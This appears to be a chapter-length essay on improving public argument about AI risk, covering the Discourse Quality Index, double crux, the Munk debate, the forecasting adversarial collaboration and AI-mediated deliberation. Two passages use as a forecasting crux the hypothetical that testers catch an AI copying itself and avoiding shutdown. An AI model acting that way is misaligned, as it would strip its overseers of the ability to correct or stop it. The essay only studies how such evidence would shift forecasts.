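Each practice has evidence for a different outcome, so the right choice depends on what an advocate wants to achieve. Personal stories can shift opinions on policy a little, friendly conversations can make people warmer towards the other party for a while, and careful listening earns trust. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that activists can also become less hostile by hearing voters' perspectives during persuasion campaigns. That would be useful in AI politics, where the people most hostile to each other are often activists and specialists.

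Deep canvassing is a slow way to win over voters, however. In the immigration experiment, the full conversation raised the share of policies that people supported by about 2.2 percentage points, a result just short of statistical significance. At that rate, 1,000 conversations of 11 minutes would win about 22 supporters for an average policy, or one for every eight hours of talking. Most voters in both parties already want AI rules, so the effort would probably achieve more with the people who write and block the bills.

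None of these experiments involved legislators or AI policy, and no study has shown that empathy of any kind changed an AI law. Sriram Krishnan's thoughtful exchange with safety advocates in 2025 did not lead to a federal law. A researcher could test the effect of empathy more directly by pairing congressional staff from rival offices to negotiate a draft AI bill. Half the pairs would first have to state each other's objections correctly, and the researcher would check whether those pairs agreed on more of the text.

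## Standards for the quality of argument

The last remedy in premise 5 is better argument. A good public argument about AI risk gives reasons, states opponents' views fairly, admits uncertainty and makes claims that other people can check. These standards do not require politeness. "AI companies are reckless" is hard to check because people can disagree about what counts as reckless. "This company released its model before finishing the safety tests it had promised" is just as hostile, but a journalist could find out whether it is true.

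A probability alone doesn't show how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from missing information. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has looked at. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Someone who answers "about 40%" leaves out that looking at the die would settle most of the question. CSET thinks that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance. A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% would therefore be more informative if they also said what new information would change the figure, and by how much.

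### The Discourse Quality Index

In *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues turned some of these standards into a scoring system called the Discourse Quality Index. They based it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it after free argument. Coders read a debate speech by speech and score each speech that contains a demand (a proposal about what to decide) on seven items.

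In a debate on a bill that would make every AI developer pay for an outside audit, a supporter might say, "Pass this bill now, because the AI companies are out of control. Their whining about trade secrets is a lie, and everyone who repeats it is on their payroll."

An opponent says: "I oppose this bill as it stands. An audit costs a start-up as much as a large company, so small firms would close and the whole country would have fewer products to choose from. Supporters are right that companies should not audit themselves, and patients deserve AI tools that work. I would vote for audits of the biggest developers."

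| Item | Codes | Supporter | Opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts them off; 1: neither happens | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2: one complete argument; 3: two or more | 1 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the worst off (a speech can get 0, 2a and 2b together) | 0 | 0 and 2a |
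| Respect for the groups the policy would help | 0: only negative remarks; 1: no explicit remarks; 2: at least one positive remark | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for other people's demands | As above | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions and disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them | 1 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise; 1: a compromise that belongs to a different debate; 2: a compromise on the present question | 0 | 2 |

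The supporter gives a reason but does not explain how an audit would bring the companies under control. The opponent's argument is complete because it connects the cost of an audit to the harm to the country.

Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a House of Commons debate about women's issues in February 1998. They added up only the items that varied between speeches and tended to rise and fall together. One version of the total combines justification, respect for groups and a point for any appeal to the common good, with a maximum of 6. The supporter scores 2 on that version and the opponent scores 5, while the Commons average was about 4. The invented opponent also offers a compromise, which none of the 56 Commons speeches did.

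It is hard to say whether 4 is a good score because, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out, researchers have not established thresholds for high and low quality. Two coders agreed on 461 of 504 judgements about the Commons debate, which is reassuring, but both had helped to write the index and neither had taken a side in the debate.

Coders using the index also don't check whether audits really cost small firms as much as a speaker claims, so a fluent speaker could get full marks for an argument based on a false number. They don't check whether the speaker has described the other side accurately, and they give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

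### How to argue with an opponent

Several practices address these gaps. The simplest is to restate an opponent's view before criticising it, and to revise the restatement until the opponent accepts it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised this rule, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Restating a view this way differs from inventing the best possible case for the other side, which an opponent may not recognise as their own.

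It is easy to misreport someone's position even with good intentions. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) included a table of the speakers' positions in a public debate on AI that year. It gave the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50%. Bengio replied that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop. Von Wendt got this central number wrong even though he agreed with Bengio about the danger and had watched the debate closely.

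In the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, people try to pass as supporters of a view they reject. Safety advocates, for example, would answer questions about AI policy twice, once as themselves and once as if they were accelerationists. Real accelerationists would then read the second set mixed with genuine answers from their own camp and guess which were fake. An advocate whose imitations fool the judges about half the time understands the other side well. A skilled propagandist might also pass easily, because the test measures only understanding.

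"Double crux" is a method for finding the belief that a disagreement depends on. Two people who disagree about a law each list the beliefs that, if proved false, would change their mind about it. They look for a belief on one list that contradicts a belief on the other, and then argue about that. For example, an accelerationist and a safety advocate might find that each would change their mind about compulsory testing if they were wrong about whether tests can detect dangerous abilities.

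Finding a crux doesn't guarantee that evidence will narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 testers will catch an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if that happens and 5% if it doesn't, which averages out at 20%. A sceptic thinks such a finding is 10% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5.5% with it and 0.5% without it, which averages out at 1%. They start 19 percentage points apart. The gap shrinks to 4.5 points if the testers find nothing, but grows to 24.5 points if they find the behaviour, even though both people become more worried.

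In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of these projects. About 34% said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One scholar said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, although serious conflicts were rare. Everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished their project, so the survey provides little evidence about collaborations that were abandoned.

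### Debates in front of an audience

Most public arguments about AI risk use none of these practices. In June 2023, the Munk Debates in Canada held a debate on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion against the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, and then they argued freely for about 40 minutes.

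Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, because the side that gains votes wins. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards. But the voting system had broken down and people voted later by email, so the three-point change may only reflect who replied. Either way, few of the 92% who had said beforehand that they might change their minds seem to have done so.

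Viewers of the debate disagreed about who had argued better. Von Wendt, who admitted to being heavily biased, thought that Bengio and Tegmark had far stronger arguments. A reader who had also watched it thought that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and that Tegmark attacked positions nobody held.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 changed its audience's views more, but had only one main speaker. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk if nobody restrained the AI companies rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

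Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern would be expected if the arguments were good but already familiar to experts, or if they were weak in ways that only experts could spot. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares was evaluating his own event. A talk by a sceptic, with the same moderator and a similar audience, would show whether newcomers move towards the speaker's view whoever is speaking.

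### What happened when forecasters took two months

The best test of careful argument about AI risk ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were experts the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Both groups read, made forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

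The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

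Two months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics and the worried group, and many participants attributed their own changes of mind to something other than the argument. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out the first point in that group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

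The Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so a large gap was expected. But long discussion also failed to narrow the gap in an earlier tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, yet neither group changed the other's views much.

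The collaboration did clarify the disagreement. The groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become, so arguing about that would have wasted their time. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The worried group also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the sceptics, who wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

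One of the best cruxes was whether an independent group such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions differently, by asking experts to draw networks showing how the answer to one question should change the forecast for the next. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so asking the same 22 people again would show whether the sceptics have changed their forecasts as much as they said evidence would lead them to.

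One reader argued that the worried group should have conceded more, because a good argument should have some effect on clever people with excellent forecasting records. This objection has some merit, but superforecasters mostly earned those records on questions settled within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

The disagreement also matters less for policy than it appears to, because someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still want a law that requires companies to test for the risk. A 0.12% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 10 million expected deaths, and many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high.

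### Rivals who wrote a text together

Two widely read publications from April 2025 illustrate this. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, expects AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. The two sides argued at length. On the *AI 2027* side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground between the two views was hard to find.

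In July 2025, three people from or close to the two camps attended a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher on neither writing team, then drafted a joint statement from his conversations with both teams, and they rewrote it until it represented all of them. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that November. It lists 11 points of agreement.

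Several of these points bear directly on legislation. Both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine the most advanced systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They also agree that researchers have not solved the problem of making AI reliably follow human values, and that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI very fast. They still disagree about whether AI will improve that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the need for real-world feedback to slow it down.

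Both teams could sign this without changing their minds about the long-term future, so better argument clarified their disagreement but did not remove it. That may be enough for someone drafting an audit law. But both teams could still be wrong where they agree, for example in their forecast that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

The joint text also had favourable conditions, with five main signatories and a trusted go-between, none of them running for office. Negotiators in Congress would have to agree on details the text leaves open, such as who pays the auditors and whether states can go further.

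### AI mediators and deliberative polls

Finding a go-between like Carlini for every dispute would be difficult, but AI might do part of the job. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator in experiments with 5,734 people. Each member of a small group wrote their opinion on a social or political question. The model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them in response to the members' criticisms.

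People preferred an AI model's statements to human mediators' 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided after the mediation, but not when their members only shared opinions. The model presented the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but was not significantly better at including the minority's.

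The finding is promising, though 56% is only a modest lead over the human mediators. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that little research has tested such systems. A group can also agree on a statement because it is vague. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. People who never speak to each other may not build such relationships. In AI policy, few critics of Google would let its model draft a compromise on rules that bind the company. Critics might accept an open model that both sides had tested.

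In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The results show what people think once they have considered a subject, which would be useful for AI because most voters know so little about the bills. Meta and Stanford University ran a large exercise of this kind in 2023, a forum on generative AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* mentions it as an attempt to involve the public. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, and most accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to one. The findings are little guide to public views on catastrophic risk or on what the law should require, and Meta had an interest in the answers.

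### "They profit from fear"

People on every side of the AI debate dismiss claims by pointing to what the speaker stands to gain. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes how talk of extinction benefits technology companies. Such talk attracts investors, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and it can shape regulation in the companies' favour. Media companies also gain, because frightening stories draw readers. The paper adds that these benefits exist whether or not the danger is real. The profits therefore cannot show that the danger is unreal.

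A company's motive to exaggerate danger can make its warning almost worthless as evidence, but it cannot turn the warning into evidence of safety. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker announces that it is. If fear attracts customers, the maker might say this 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, and the listener's estimate should rise only to 11%. If a false alarm would drive customers away, the maker might still say it 90% of the time when it is true but only 10% of the time when it is false, and the estimate should rise to 50%.

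Motives matter most when listeners have to take someone's word. If a company reports alarming results from tests that nobody else can see, its interests are a good reason for doubt, and an independent audit is a good way to check the results. Motives matter much less when the whole argument is public. A reader can judge the claim that audits hurt small firms by looking at what audits cost, no matter who makes the claim. C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for the habit of explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are wrong.

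The argument from motive also applies to both warnings and reassurances, and a listener who uses it against only one of them is choosing a side. Companies gain from reassurance as well as from fear, since customers and regulators both prefer safe products. Von Wendt, for example, wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came from his job as chief AI scientist at Meta.

The date of a claim can help show whether self-interest produced it. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. His stake in the company therefore did not create the belief, although it may affect which remedies he now prefers. Company motives deserve the most suspicion when the debate is about remedies. A company is likely to favour whichever risk-reducing law hurts its rivals most, and critics who suspect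 regulatory capture can look for this in the text of a bill.

Safety groups have motives as well, since they need donations and their staff need the problem to stay important. One reader of the forecasting study pointed to a non-financial motive for the worried people, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The sceptical forecasters, by contrast, had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2 or 3%.

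The same test applies to these groups. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, giving up his job was good evidence that he was sincere, though he also gained an enormous audience, and sincerity doesn't make someone right. Anyone could examine his argument about why the companies keep racing, but his account of what researchers privately believed depended on trust. That account became more credible when Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. A group that tests models can reduce the need for trust by publishing its methods, so that someone with the opposite motive can repeat the tests.

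### When fairness misleads

Giving both sides equal weight can mislead people if the evidence strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in *Balance as Bias* (2004) that about half of the articles they sampled from leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming. This journalistic habit could easily have led readers to think scientists were far more divided than they were.

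AI risk is different because experts disagree about how large it is. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. A panel with one person who is certain of doom and one who sees no danger would represent few of these researchers. A reporter could instead give the spread of estimates and ask why they differ. False balance is more of a risk on narrower questions. An article that gave equal space to the claim that researchers have already solved alignment would mislead readers, since even Kapoor and Narayanan say it remains unsolved.

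Another objection is that powerful people use demands for civility to silence urgent warnings. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that calls for calm, reasoned discussion favour people who already have status and have learned to talk that way. The Discourse Quality Index is partly open to this criticism. A translator who speaks only about what AI has done to translators gets a 0 for the content of her justification, because she has mentioned a particular group. She can also get a 2b, the code for appeals to help those who are worst off, if she knows to say that the law should help them.

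However, Steenbergen and colleagues warn that institutions often require polite forms that reveal little about genuine respect. In the 1998 debate, a Conservative MP told a Labour opponent, "The hon. Lady is absolutely right", then mocked her party for having broken discrimination law. The coders marked him as disparaging her argument. A warning that a company may kill people can be rude and frightening but still well argued, and critics who complain only about its tone have not answered its argument.

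Bad-faith opponents are harder to deal with, and the index does not help identify them. Habermas thought that speakers should be sincere, but Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders cannot observe it. An opponent who wants delay can keep asking for more evidence, as tobacco companies did for decades. Safety advocates can limit this by asking in advance what evidence or change to the bill would be enough. If a trade group says that audits would expose trade secrets, advocates can offer strict confidentiality rules. If the group then raises a new objection each time the last one is met, the advocates have learned that secrecy was not the real issue, and can stop negotiating and make their case to legislators instead.

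Restraint may still be a disadvantage when the other side shows none. In the Munk debate, Mitchell called her opponents' fears ungrounded speculation, while Bengio and Tegmark stayed respectful. Von Wendt suspected that Mitchell's scorn made LeCun look moderate, as radical activists can do for their allies, but also thought it hurt her own reputation. One reader disagreed, thinking audiences took it for confidence. The debate's vote shifted by only three points and was unreliable, so it cannot show whether Mitchell's scorn helped her side.

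Some standards of argument probably hinder an advocate more than others. Checking a number before using it takes only time, and describing opponents' views accurately makes it harder for them to claim misrepresentation. Admitting uncertainty seems riskier, because opponents can quote the admission. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range reduced people's trust only slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it more. An advocate who believes the risk of catastrophe is between 5 and 30% would therefore probably lose little trust by saying so, and could still call the companies reckless for accepting that risk.
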